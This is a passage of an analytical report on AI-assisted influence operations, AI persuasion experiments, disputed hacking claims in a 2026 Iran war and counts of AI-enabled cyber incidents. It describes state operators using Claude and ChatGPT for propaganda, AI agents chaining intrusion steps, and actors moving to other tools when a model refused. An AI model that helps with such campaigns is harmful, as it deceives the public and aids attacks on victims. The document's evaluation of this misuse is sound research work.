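| MEK outlets impersonating Iranians | None; an opposition group in exile | Two |
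| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | None found | One |

The Central African case has the best outside support. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that had already reported that Wagner created and funded the radio station involved. The project also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The operator, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write scripts with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, to score the station's staff and to recommend whom to dismiss. The campaign reached Category Four because a real FM station broadcast the material every day.

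Anthropic describes the Iranian cases as "state-aligned", a weaker term than its own findings support. It says each operator worked within or on behalf of a named state institution, one of which belongs to the culture ministry. The evidence includes conversations in which the operators named their employers and documents with official branding. An outsider could fake either, but these users had tried to hide their location from Anthropic, so they probably weren't trying to be caught.

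In the case from the Emirates, the operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council in the name of a Sudanese human rights organisation whose identity the operation had borrowed. Anthropic says in its list of trends that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious version is safer to rely on, because Anthropic can see little of an operation once it is live.

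### Almost nine thousand articles and few readers

The operation run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency, is the clearest case of large output with little reach. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for about 70 fake local news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and shared them. Most of the content drew little observable engagement from real people.

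The Iranian operators placed about one ninetieth as many articles as LKM but reached a category two steps higher. They reached the audiences of existing outlets, while LKM had to build an audience for each of its 70 sites. Most of the accounts amplifying LKM's work were its own. A report that mentioned only the 70 sites, 20 languages and six continents would make LKM sound like the greater threat.

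Publishing at high volume can also leave patterns that help investigators. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Schroeder and colleagues expect future swarms to avoid such synchrony by varying what each persona writes and when.

Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the network could build an authentic audience, so the interruption may partly explain its low reach. But the network was publishing by September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. LKM therefore had nearly three months, and perhaps much longer, to find readers.

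View counts can also mislead. In an update on a Russian operation with an African offshoot called Newstop Africa, OpenAI counted roughly 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, or about 5,100 each. The offshoot's main X account had 172 followers, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. Some viewers may have stopped watching after a few seconds.

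A more elaborate front doesn't guarantee an audience either. In August 2026 OpenAI described a fake research institute, very likely run from Russia, that had an index of national "sovereignty" favoring Russia. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI reviewed had come from elsewhere online. Some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, but OpenAI judged the campaign's audiences relatively small.

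Low human readership doesn't always mean an influence operation has failed. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. They think it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. If so, evaluating the network requires testing whether chatbots repeat its claims, because page views and article counts don't measure that.

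### The GoLaxy papers

Leaked documents can reveal plans that no AI company would see. In an August 2025 New York Times essay, *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. GoLaxy has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, so it is at least state-linked.

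Goldstein and Benson say the papers describe a system that gathers social media data, profiles individuals and writes messages suited to each of them. The messages would come from realistic false accounts that adjust to the responses they get. This is close to the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Goldstein and Benson say GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. They also say it worked on campaigns in Hong Kong around the 2020 national security law and in Taiwan before the 2024 election.

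The papers are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and whom it was studying, but much weaker evidence that the system ran as described. Companies exaggerate in documents meant for customers, and a profile of a senator doesn't show that a false account ever wrote to a senator. The essay doesn't identify a set of live accounts that outsiders could examine, so nobody can use it to measure reach or effect. It also doesn't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign against Americans. GoLaxy has denied building a network of bots and says its products rely on public data.

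Language models that could write convincing posts in bulk were not widely available until late 2022, so any work GoLaxy did in Hong Kong in 2020 probably did not involve anything like today's agents. The older campaigns and the newer product description, taken together, do not show that China had already used an AI swarm there.

### What persuasion experiments found

Experiments can measure an argument's effect directly by comparing people who encountered it with similar people who didn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.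 A control group chatted about something neutral.

The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
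| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI, against the same debaters | About 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |

The last two rows come from a second study, in which the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. Their scores rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, rather than from insight into the listener.

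AI persuasion affects behaviour as well as stated opinions. In a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

A propagandist who wants to stay hidden would have less room to argue, because a covert chatbot might have to wait for the user to raise a subject, while one that argues openly can spend a whole conversation on it. How hard the model argues also matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no measurable persuasive effect from ordinary informational chats, but a clear effect when researchers told the model to argue for a side.

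If a state could influence a chatbot used by millions of voters, even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election. None of the campaigns described above had that kind of influence over a chatbot. Their operators were customers of American AI companies and had to find their own audiences.

### Why these effects don't carry over to posts

Posts from a false social media account appear in a feed that people scroll through, next to jokes, family photographs and arguments for the opposite view, so the account can't count on 14 minutes of anyone's attention.

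The lack of conversation explains part of the difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared AI conversations with a fixed message written by AI, and found the conversations 41 percent more persuasive with one model and 52 percent more with another. Those figures imply that the fixed messages moved people by about 7 points, which is still a large effect. But the participants had agreed to take part and were shown the message.

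Suppose one in a hundred people shown a post reads it as carefully as a study participant would (the number is invented). If those readers' views shifted by 7 points and nobody else's changed, the average shift among everyone shown the post would be 0.07 points. Some of that shift would also fade, as in the same research, where 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation remained a month later.

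Laboratory studies also have an advantage in their choice of subject. Hackenburg and colleagues used issues that the debaters had picked as promising, and measured persuasion immediately after the conversation. A government trying to turn Latin Americans against Ukraine, or Iranians against an exiled opposition leader, can't choose whichever topic people are most willing to reconsider.

Social media might also influence people in ways these experiments don't test. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms would work mainly by creating a false impression of what most people think, because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers. Experiments in which one chatbot argues with one person provide little evidence about this effect. They therefore don't justify dismissing the swarm projection or claiming that a thousand false accounts would each move their readers by 13 points.

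The results apply best to private messages, where a false account can hold a real conversation. The closest documented case is the impersonation of the Iranian activist, whose contacts were also more likely to believe the messages because they trusted him. But the operation built detailed profiles of only dozens of people and sent its invented headline to a little over 30. Private conversations may persuade better than posts, but each one requires a person who is willing to take part.

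### The campaigns nobody caught

Takedown reports describe only the campaigns that someone detected. If the most effective campaigns stay hidden, the published cases will make influence operations look less effective than they are.

The objection is partly right, and OpenAI's Russian case supports it. In March a fact-checker reported on a related false video about Ecuador, and in May the fake recording appeared in Bolivia, but OpenAI did not publish its findings until October. Until then, the fakes were public but no public account tied them to one Russian operation. Similar campaigns may be running now without having been attributed, especially if their operators use open-weight models, whose use no AI company can monitor.

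Closing accounts doesn't necessarily end a campaign. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes users linked to Chinese law enforcement who planned influence campaigns and forged documents. When OpenAI's model refused some requests, related efforts continued with other tools, so OpenAI could not have measured the whole campaign's reach from its own records.

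Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which comes from outside the AI companies, also found that operations relying on mass-produced, low-quality AI content achieved minimal engagement on publicly visible measures. This makes it less likely that AI companies are playing down the success of people who misuse their tools. The selection problem remains, because Graphika can also study only the operations that somebody has found, and sloppy ones are easier to find.

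A hidden campaign still needs to reach many people to have much effect. Journalists, fact-checkers or opponents will probably notice a false story that persuades large numbers of people, even if they misidentify its source. A large, successful campaign that nobody notices is therefore less plausible than a successful story whose author is unknown. The exceptions are campaigns confined to private messages or aimed at a handful of officials, where a small audience would be enough.

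Researchers can also study a well-known campaign in depth instead of counting takedowns. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran false accounts during the 2016 American election. It found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, although the agency was so famous that many people assumed it had worked. They add that the agency wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust as well, so it may have had effects that can't be detected by measuring opinions and turnout.

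We can't use the takedown reports to calculate what share of influence operations succeed, because nobody knows how many there are. We can use them to test the narrower claim that easily produced AI content attracts an audience, and LKM's 8,913 articles are a clear counterexample. The reports also can't show that AI explains the successes they describe. OpenAI said the October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

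## Attack claims made in wartime, when reporting is restricted

During a war, a claim to have hacked the enemy can work as an influence operation even if the attack failed or never happened. It may frighten one side and encourage the other before anyone has checked it. Journalists who would normally check such claims may be unable to reach the victim or publish what they find.

The main recent example is the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones, and hackers on both sides were active. Iran and Israel had already fought for twelve days in June 2025, and several hacker groups claimed attacks in both wars.

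### How news from Iran dried up

On the first day of the 2026 war, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured Iran's internet connectivity at 4 percent of its ordinary level. bne IntelliNews' *Iran plunges into near-total internet blackout as US-Israeli strikes continue* (2026) also reported the group's warning that the disruption would make events in the country harder to observe. DW reported that connectivity was about 1 percent after 120 hours. International access did not start to return until 26 May.

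Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), a report on the first week, describes how independent and reformist outlets stopped publishing while the state-linked agencies Tasnim, Fars and Mehr stayed online. Iran blocked incoming international calls, so reporters abroad couldn't phone people inside the country. Some Iranians received a text message, apparently from the police, threatening to cut off their phone lines if they kept connecting to the foreign internet.

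*Iran's Digital Darkness* reports that sending videos and images could also lead to prosecution. As an example of what people were told instead, it cites state television's claim that Iran had shot down American F-35 jets. The speaker of parliament eventually said that there had only been an explosion near one of them.

Israel has a much freer press, but its journalists must submit some security-related reports to a military censor before publication. During the June 2025 war, the censor tightened the rules on showing where missiles had landed. A successful hack of an Israeli defence company might therefore stay out of the Israeli news, so a lack of coverage there doesn't disprove a claimed attack.

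Victims in both countries also had a reason to say nothing, since publicly admitting an attack would show the enemy that it had worked. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a review by the American security firm SentinelOne, notes that Iranian accounts of incidents are sometimes too vague for readers to tell an attack from a technical failure.

### Who caused the blackout

In the first days, the Iranian government, enemy hackers or bombs could have caused the shutdown. TechRadar's *Near-complete shutdown* (2026) mentioned all three possibilities. CSIS wrote early in the war that it was unclear whether Iran, the United States or Israel was responsible.

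The technical evidence points mainly to the government as the cause of Iran's internet outage. In *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026), Madory, an analyst at the network monitoring company Kentik, shows that most traffic disappeared at 07:06 UTC on 28 February and much of the rest at 11:47. Filterwatch reports the same two stages at Iran's three main operators, a pattern that bombing would be unlikely to produce across three separate companies.

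Iran's networks also kept sending route announcements, which tell other networks which addresses they can deliver traffic to. Severed cables would normally remove many of those announcements. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026), Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that the state company that runs the country's international gateway was discarding the traffic instead. This let the authorities leave selected users connected.

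Officials more or less confirmed this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes government spokeswoman Fatemeh Mohajerani as saying on 10 March that "for those who can carry our voice further, opportunities will be provided". Five days later the foreign minister gave CBS News an interview over Zoom. Factnameh's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) treats Mohajerani's statements that month as an official admission of the shutdown.

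Hackers who had taken over the gateway could also have discarded the traffic. But they would have had little reason to keep the foreign minister online, and Iran would probably have regained control in less than twelve weeks. There is therefore good evidence that the government was responsible for the blackout as a whole, although CSIS's caution was reasonable at the time.

It is still unclear how much the attacks on Iran added to the disruption from the government's own shutdown, especially in the first days. Filterwatch thinks that further outages on 1 March may have come from damage to cables, power supplies or network hubs. Madory found that the routes of the state broadcaster, which had been a target of air strikes, disappeared for 17 hours from that evening. On 2 March General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications.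 Outsiders can't easily separate these effects from the shutdown, because damaged and healthy networks look much the same from outside when the gateway is closed.

The two explanations can also be linked. In June 2025 Mohajerani confirmed an earlier shutdown and gave enemy cyberattacks and internet-controlled drones as the reasons, according to Security Affairs' *Iran confirmed it shut down internet to protect the country against cyberattacks*. Iran may have had a real security motive on both occasions, but a shutdown also stops people from organising protests and sending out pictures.

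### Handala and the attack on Stryker

Many of the best-known claims came from Handala, a persona named after a Palestinian cartoon character. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized four web domains that it said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled. Two were Handala's, and another belonged to Homeland Justice, the persona behind claimed attacks on Albania. The department linked the four domains through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and similar methods. Handala's website was running again a day later, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

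Handala's claims vary greatly in how much of them anyone else has confirmed, as do other claims from the war:

| Claim | Best support | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Handala attacked the medical company Stryker, March 2026 | Stryker's statements and stock market filing; the Justice Department | Handala's figures for erased systems and stolen data |
| Iranian hackers disrupted US industrial equipment, by April 2026 | A joint warning from six US agencies | Whether one group was behind every case |
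| Hackers attacked Jordan's wheat silo system, March 2026 | Jordan's cyber agency, which says it stopped them | How far the hackers got |
| Handala could have cut off water in California, June 2026 | Published files that support access to other systems | Any control over water |
| Handala broke into the phones of hundreds of Israeli security personnel, September 2026 | Photographs that Handala published | Where the photographs came from |
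| The US and Israel carried out the "largest cyberattack in history", February 2026 | Media reports; a US general's general statement | Its size and most of its effects |

The attack on Stryker is the strongest case. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that on 11 March the company sent many employees home and Handala claimed responsibility. Nobody had yet confirmed an Iranian role. The next day, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledged that the attack had disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals later had to reschedule some operations that used custom-made implants.

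Even an honest victim may need nearly two weeks to get basic facts right. Stryker repeatedly told customers that it had found no sign of malware, then said on 23 March that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other systems, so the reassurance to customers still held.

The size of the damage is harder to establish. Handala claimed to have erased 200,000 systems. *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026) reports that figure alongside the company's much narrower filing. CSIS refers to tens of thousands of devices, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) to thousands. SentinelOne says Stryker has not validated Handala's numbers. Readers can rely on the reports of disruption, but the estimates differ too much to rely on any particular count.

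CSIS also names two Handala targets, Stryker and a supplier to Britain's National Health Service. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the health service had trouble with orders from Stryker, so the supplier may be Stryker itself, and CSIS may have counted one attack twice.

There is no public evidence that AI agents took part. The attackers misused Stryker's own device management system. Such a system lets an administrator send one instruction to thousands of machines, so an attacker who controls the system can do large-scale damage without AI.

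### Claims with less behind them

Jordan's National Cybersecurity Center confirmed that it had thwarted an Iranian attack on the country's wheat silo management system, according to *Iran’s Pro-Regime Hackers Cannot Back Up Their Claims of Successful Cyber Attacks* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank. The statement is good evidence that someone attempted an attack, but a government has an interest in saying it failed. CSIS lists the case simply as the "hacking" of a wheat facility, which readers could take to mean that the attack succeeded. Neither account mentions AI.

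In June 2026 Handala claimed that it had hacked California Water Service and could have interrupted the water supply. SentinelOne concludes that the published material supports the claim of access to customers' billing data and to a positioning system that field crews use. The utility's preliminary findings showed no disruption to water, wastewater or billing.

SentinelOne suggests checking claims about industrial equipment in steps. An analyst first establishes that the system and date are genuine, then asks whether the hackers could see the controls, use them and change a setting, and finally whether the change affected the industrial process and caused physical harm. A screenshot of a control panel may establish only that the system and date are genuine and that the hackers could see the controls. Handala's material on California did not show access to the equipment that treats or distributes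 water.

Other claims rest on real but unimpressive material. In March a pro-Iranian group published photographs and documents from an account belonging to FBI director Kash Patel. Klepper (2026), in *There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported*, notes that many of them appeared to be more than a decade old. Breaching an old personal account is embarrassing but does not give access to the FBI's systems.

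In September, Press TV's *Handala hacker group publishes selfie images of 700 Israeli ‘security’ personnel* (2026) repeated Handala's claim to have taken pictures through the front cameras of people's phones. The Iranian state owns Press TV, and the US says it also runs the Handala persona, so the report doesn't independently confirm the claim. The selfies could also have come from social media or an older leak. Investigators would need to examine some of the phones to test the claim.

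Handala has also used methods that need no hacking. On the day of Israel's election in October 2026, it posted pictures of bouquets and letters outside voting centres, as Combs (2026) reported in *Iran-linked Handala hacking group sends bouquets and letters to Israel polling sites*. In November, according to Walla's *בלי חשמל ובלי מים* (2026), it claimed to have handed out leaflets in Tel Aviv that threatened Israel's electricity and water if Israel attacked Iran. The pictures, if genuine, show that someone in Israel delivered the flowers, but they are not evidence that Handala can turn off the power.

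### The "largest cyberattack in history"

SecurityWeek's *US-Israel and Iran Trade Cyberattacks* relayed wartime reports that the United States and Israel had broken into Iran's energy and aviation systems and disrupted government services, news sites and the Revolutionary Guard's communications. Some people called this the "largest cyberattack in history".

The description of the attack on Iran as the "largest" doesn't specify whether that means the number of machines, the cost or the number of people affected. To be the largest by cost, it would have to have caused more damage than NotPetya, the 2017 Russian malware, which the White House estimated did $10 billion of damage. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the attack on Iran.

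General Caine's statement confirms that the US carried out cyber operations and believed they worked. But he grouped them with space operations, didn't list the targets and spoke for one of the warring countries. No Iranian victim has confirmed intrusions on the scale claimed.

The blackout makes the remaining evidence ambiguous. An Iranian news site that foreigners could not open might have been hacked, bombed or just cut off by the closed gateway. Economic losses are also weak evidence of an attack. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) cites an estimate from a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce that the shutdown directly cost $30–40 million a day. That comes to about $2.6–3.5 billion over 87 days, most of which would be damage the government did to its own economy.

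The claim that hackers took over a popular prayer app is easier to accept than the rest of the story, because users could see the message they sent, "Help has arrived!", on their phones. SecurityWeek attributes the hack to pro-Western hackers, while CSIS calls it a "purported" Israeli hack. The message is evidence that someone had access to the app, but it doesn't show who sent it or that the same people had got into a power station.

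As with Handala's claim of 200,000 systems, some real operation therefore lies behind this claim, but the operation's size is unproven. The US and Israel have much stronger hacking forces than Iran, which makes a large attack more plausible but doesn't show that this one broke a record.

### What part AI played

None of the available accounts of these attacks, or of the later refrigeration attacks in Europe, contains evidence that an AI agent chose and carried out the steps.

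The closest evidence of an AI agent is a Handala script for erasing data, which SentinelOne says analysts judged likely to be AI-assisted. If AI helped write the script, it acted as an adviser rather than an agent. SentinelOne also thinks Iranian hackers probably use AI to do existing work more efficiently, including translation, lures and impersonation.

AI was more visible in wartime propaganda. Klepper describes a fake image of sunken American warships that had received more than 100 million views. SecurityWeek mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Anthropic's AI to help with an air attack. That report is about bombing, so it isn't evidence that AI agents hacked Iran's power grid.

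The lack of evidence of AI agents is only moderately informative. Investigators learned about Vapor Panda's agents because the group left a server exposed, and Iranian victims had little chance to share logs with foreign experts. Attacks on either side could have involved agents, but Iranian hackers would have needed either a way past their own government's blackout to use an American AI service or a model on their own machines.

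### Why both sides exaggerate, hide and recycle

A false claim takes almost no effort to make but can take the target a great deal of work to check. SentinelOne notes that a persona may start publishing data and threatening employees while the victim is still working out what happened. The victim must then investigate its network, answer customers and protect staff, even if the persona's figures are invented.

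Pierre-Yves Amiot of Orange Cyberdefense told AFP, in an article carried by CP24, that Handala wanted to keep people unsure and make itself look extremely active. Governments on the other side also have an incentive to advertise success, because doing so reassures their public and may discourage the enemy. A government under attack can also exaggerate the danger to justify a shutdown.

Successful spies usually have an incentive to keep quiet. AFP's *Iran hacking capability still a threat despite war damage* (2026) reports that suspected Iranian hackers had broken into surveillance cameras in Israel, Cyprus and four Gulf states, probably to choose targets or assess damage from strikes. It also relays reports that Israel had used hacked cameras in Tehran to plan the strike that killed Khamenei. Announcing the hacks would have led the owners to disconnect the cameras, so the most prominent claims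 in a war may concern the least useful attacks.

Reusing old material lets a group look active when it can't do much. FDD suggests that the blackout may have forced Iranian hackers to reuse old operations and personas. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a study of the June 2025 war by Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, describes a case from later that year. In October 2025 the persona Cyber Isnaad Front claimed to have stolen documents on Israeli weapons, and few people noticed. In November another persona, Cyber Toufan, published the same images as part of its own supposed hack and received wide coverage, particularly in Australia.

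State media can also make a new persona look established. Graphika found that Tasnim was promoting Cyber Isnaad Front within two days of the group opening its Telegram channel. The group, which Graphika assesses with medium confidence to be an Iranian front, claimed to have broken the "backbone" of the Israeli army's communications. Graphika found that most pro-Iranian attacks in that war had very limited impact and remained unproven.

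### Two readings of the quiet first weeks

Many experts expected extensive Iranian state cyberattacks after 28 February, but at first they saw little. SecurityWeek's *Iran Cyber Front* (2026) collected statements from several security firms in the first days of the war. CrowdStrike had detected no large state campaign, and Cisco Talos saw no significant increase in state-linked activity. Activist groups were much more vocal, but another firm, Hudson Rock, found that many of the breaches they claimed were fake.

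One reading is that Iran carried out few attacks because it couldn't do more. CSIS suggests that bombing had damaged Iran's equipment and perhaps killed some of its cyber commanders. The remaining hackers had to cope with their own country's blackout. According to FDD, Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, thought operators were probably sheltering from the strikes. A country already at war could also cause damage more simply with missiles.

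Iran may instead have been active where few people could see it. SentinelOne describes Iranian hackers entering the networks of a US bank, a US airport and other organisations from early February, before the first strike. AFP reports that Check Point saw hackers using typically Iranian methods working through Starlink satellite connections, so a count of attacks from Iranian internet addresses would have missed them.

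The fall in attacks from Iran that Prince observed is weak evidence that hackers had stopped working, because almost all traffic from Iran had fallen. A 98 percent drop in attacks would only match the drop in overall traffic that Cloudflare measured on the first day. To show that hackers had stopped, he would need to track known groups across the connections they used abroad.

Whether few reports mean few attacks depends on the type of attack. Iran's blackout didn't stop investigators in America from detecting attacks there, and destructive attacks on large American companies are hard to hide, so the small number reported before the Stryker attack on 11 March probably meant there were few. Few reports of spying are much weaker evidence, because competent spies avoid discovery, and few reports from inside Iran are the weakest evidence.

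By the end of March, the security firm DigiCert had counted nearly 5,800 attacks by groups tied to Iran. Klepper describes most of the attacks linked to the war as relatively minor, so the high count doesn't rule out a lull in serious attacks.

### Checks that work from outside the country

Researchers can test some claims without a reporter on the ground, but none of the checks below could show that an attack used an AI agent. That would usually require transcripts, account records or the attacker's software.

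Connectivity measurements can establish when a country went offline and which networks went first. Comparing several kinds is important because each can fail in a different way. In Iran's 2019 shutdown, the share of its address blocks announced to the rest of the internet fell from 85.1 to 54.7 percent. During the 2026 shutdowns it stayed at 80–88 percent, so anyone watching only these announcements would have missed the shutdowns. When access returned on 26 May, the share of blocks that answered test messages rose from about 2 to 10.5 percent, while the announced share barely changed.

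Measurements from abroad don't cover Iran's domestic network, which kept running, so they might show no trace of an attack on a bank that served customers only through that network. Reported times can also be wrong. Madory's post converts 07:06 UTC to 9:36 in the morning in Iran, but the correct local time is 10:36, which matches Filterwatch's account. An error of an hour could make an outage appear to precede an air strike that came first.

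**Internet-wide scans** try to contact every public address and record which machines answer. They can show that a control panel is exposed to attack, or that a company's servers have stopped answering. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used daily scans by the company Censys, which normally found about 935,000 machines in Iran. At the lowest point of the wartime shutdown, the records listed 9,873, of which only about 3,700 were still responding. Censys keeps silent machines on its list for up to 72 hours, so its raw count lagged behind the shutdown.

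After access returned, the count rose to 3.34 million, more than three and a half times the normal level, because equipment at the gateway was replying on behalf of addresses with no machine behind them. The same false replies had made Iran appear to be slowly reconnecting in April and May. Some addresses that appeared to have survived the shutdown had never been behind the gateway, because their traffic ran through other countries.

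Even the reported length of the shutdown depends on how the days are counted. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 86 days because they date the full cut to 1 March. SentinelOne gives 88 days, which fits a start on 28 February if both the first and last days are included.

Company filings are good evidence of financial harm because listed companies can face penalties for misleading investors. Stryker reported a material effect on its first-quarter earnings but expected none on its full-year results. Whooley's full headline correctly reports that the company expected no material impact on its 2026 guidance, but omits the first-quarter effect. Filings rarely establish who was responsible for an attack, and most victims in Iran, Israel or Jordan don't have to file in the United States.

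Blockchain records can prove that money moved. In June 2025 Predatory Sparrow, a group widely suspected of links to Israel, claimed an attack on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Anyone could see about $90 million move from the exchange's wallets to addresses that contained long insults to the Revolutionary Guard. Creating such an address with a key that could spend from it would take an impossible amount of computing, so the attackers had almost certainly destroyed the money.

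The records therefore support the loss and a political motive, but they don't identify the attackers or show how they got in. Iran's government also confirmed the basic event when it mentioned a hacked exchange in explaining that month's shutdown. Graphika considers this attack and another by the same group, on Bank Sepah, far more disruptive than anything the pro-Iranian side did in the twelve-day war.

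Leaked files can contain evidence of their age and origin. The images that Cyber Toufan published still carried Cyber Isnaad Front's logo, although someone had cropped out other mentions of the group. Analysts can also compare a "new" leak with older ones, or ask the people named in it whether the details are right. Even a genuine document doesn't show how the group obtained it. The group might have bought the file, found it in somebody else's leak or taken it from a supplier instead of the company it named as its victim.

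Satellite images are most useful for testing other explanations of an outage. A crater beside a telephone exchange would make a cyberattack a less likely cause, and a power station that stays lit at night is evidence against a claim to have shut it down. Clouds, gaps between satellite passes and wartime limits on image sales can hide short events, and malware leaves nothing to photograph unless it causes visible damage. Images could confirm that Israel bombed the Tehran headquarters of Iran's cyber forces, which CSIS describes only as a "purported" attack, but not how many hackers were inside or still working elsewhere.

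## Incident counts, and how to weigh a single report

Nobody knows how many intrusions states carried out in a given period, or in how many of them an AI agent did much of the work, so researchers can't work out how often states attack with AI agents. Several organisations publish counts that sound similar, and journalists sometimes treat these as measures of how often such attacks happen.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

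In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. They identified 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques.

Anthropic banned more accounts than this over the same period. Guru and colleagues included only the accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and they don't give the total. A user banned after two suspicious requests probably left too little to classify, so the sample presumably over-represents heavy users.

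An "action" seems to mean one technique recorded for one account, since the average is just under 17 actions per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. A hacker who ran the same scan ten thousand times might therefore add only one action to the total.

About 69 percent of these users developed tools with Claude, mainly malware, and most did not use it to break into networks. Fifty-four accounts (6.5 percent) used it to spread through a network. Four in five users used Claude Code, but a hacker can have an agent write malware without giving it access to a victim's systems.

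Readers can't use the dataset to separate agent-run attacks from the rest. GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025, got the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out for how its agents chained the steps together, and MITRE's catalogue had no entry for that.

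The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The rating adds scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the "observed or potential" impact, so someone who built working malware and never used it could still score high. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also report hackers asking for more help inside networks, which better detection wouldn't obviously produce.

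The published results don't include how many of the 832 accounts had links to a state. Verizon published some of the same results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so finding them in both places doesn't add evidence.

### Google's count of zero-days

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The 2025 average agrees with an earlier Google review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

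Comparing one month with a yearly average can exaggerate the increase, since some months in 2025 must also have been above the average of eight. But 22 is nearly three times that average, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from 11. Google's researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse published fixes than to look for unknown flaws.

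None of these figures records whether an attacker used AI. Vendors and researchers disclosed about twice as many flaws in August as in January, so attackers had more to choose from. An autonomous AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, and within a week of the flaw's disclosure Google saw six groups of attackers exploiting it. The agent's role in finding the flaw doesn't show that any of those groups used AI.

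The figures also aren't limited to state operations. The Record reports that financially motivated criminals developed and exploited nine of the 2025 zero-days, and that companies selling spyware, mostly to governments, were behind others. Google warns that its count covers only what it has tracked and may change as older incidents come to light (Tarre, 2026, *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*).

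A zero-day count would also miss much of what agents have done in the documented cases. Vapor Panda's agent read mailboxes with keys from 2022, and exploit_agent attacked websites whose owners hadn't installed a published fix, so neither adds to the total of 22.

### What public databases record

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) has one of the more careful public databases. Its staff scan about 3,000 articles from 220 sources each day, and experts record 60 facts about each incident. Version 1.3 of EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, so it stops just before the first well-documented campaigns run by AI agents.

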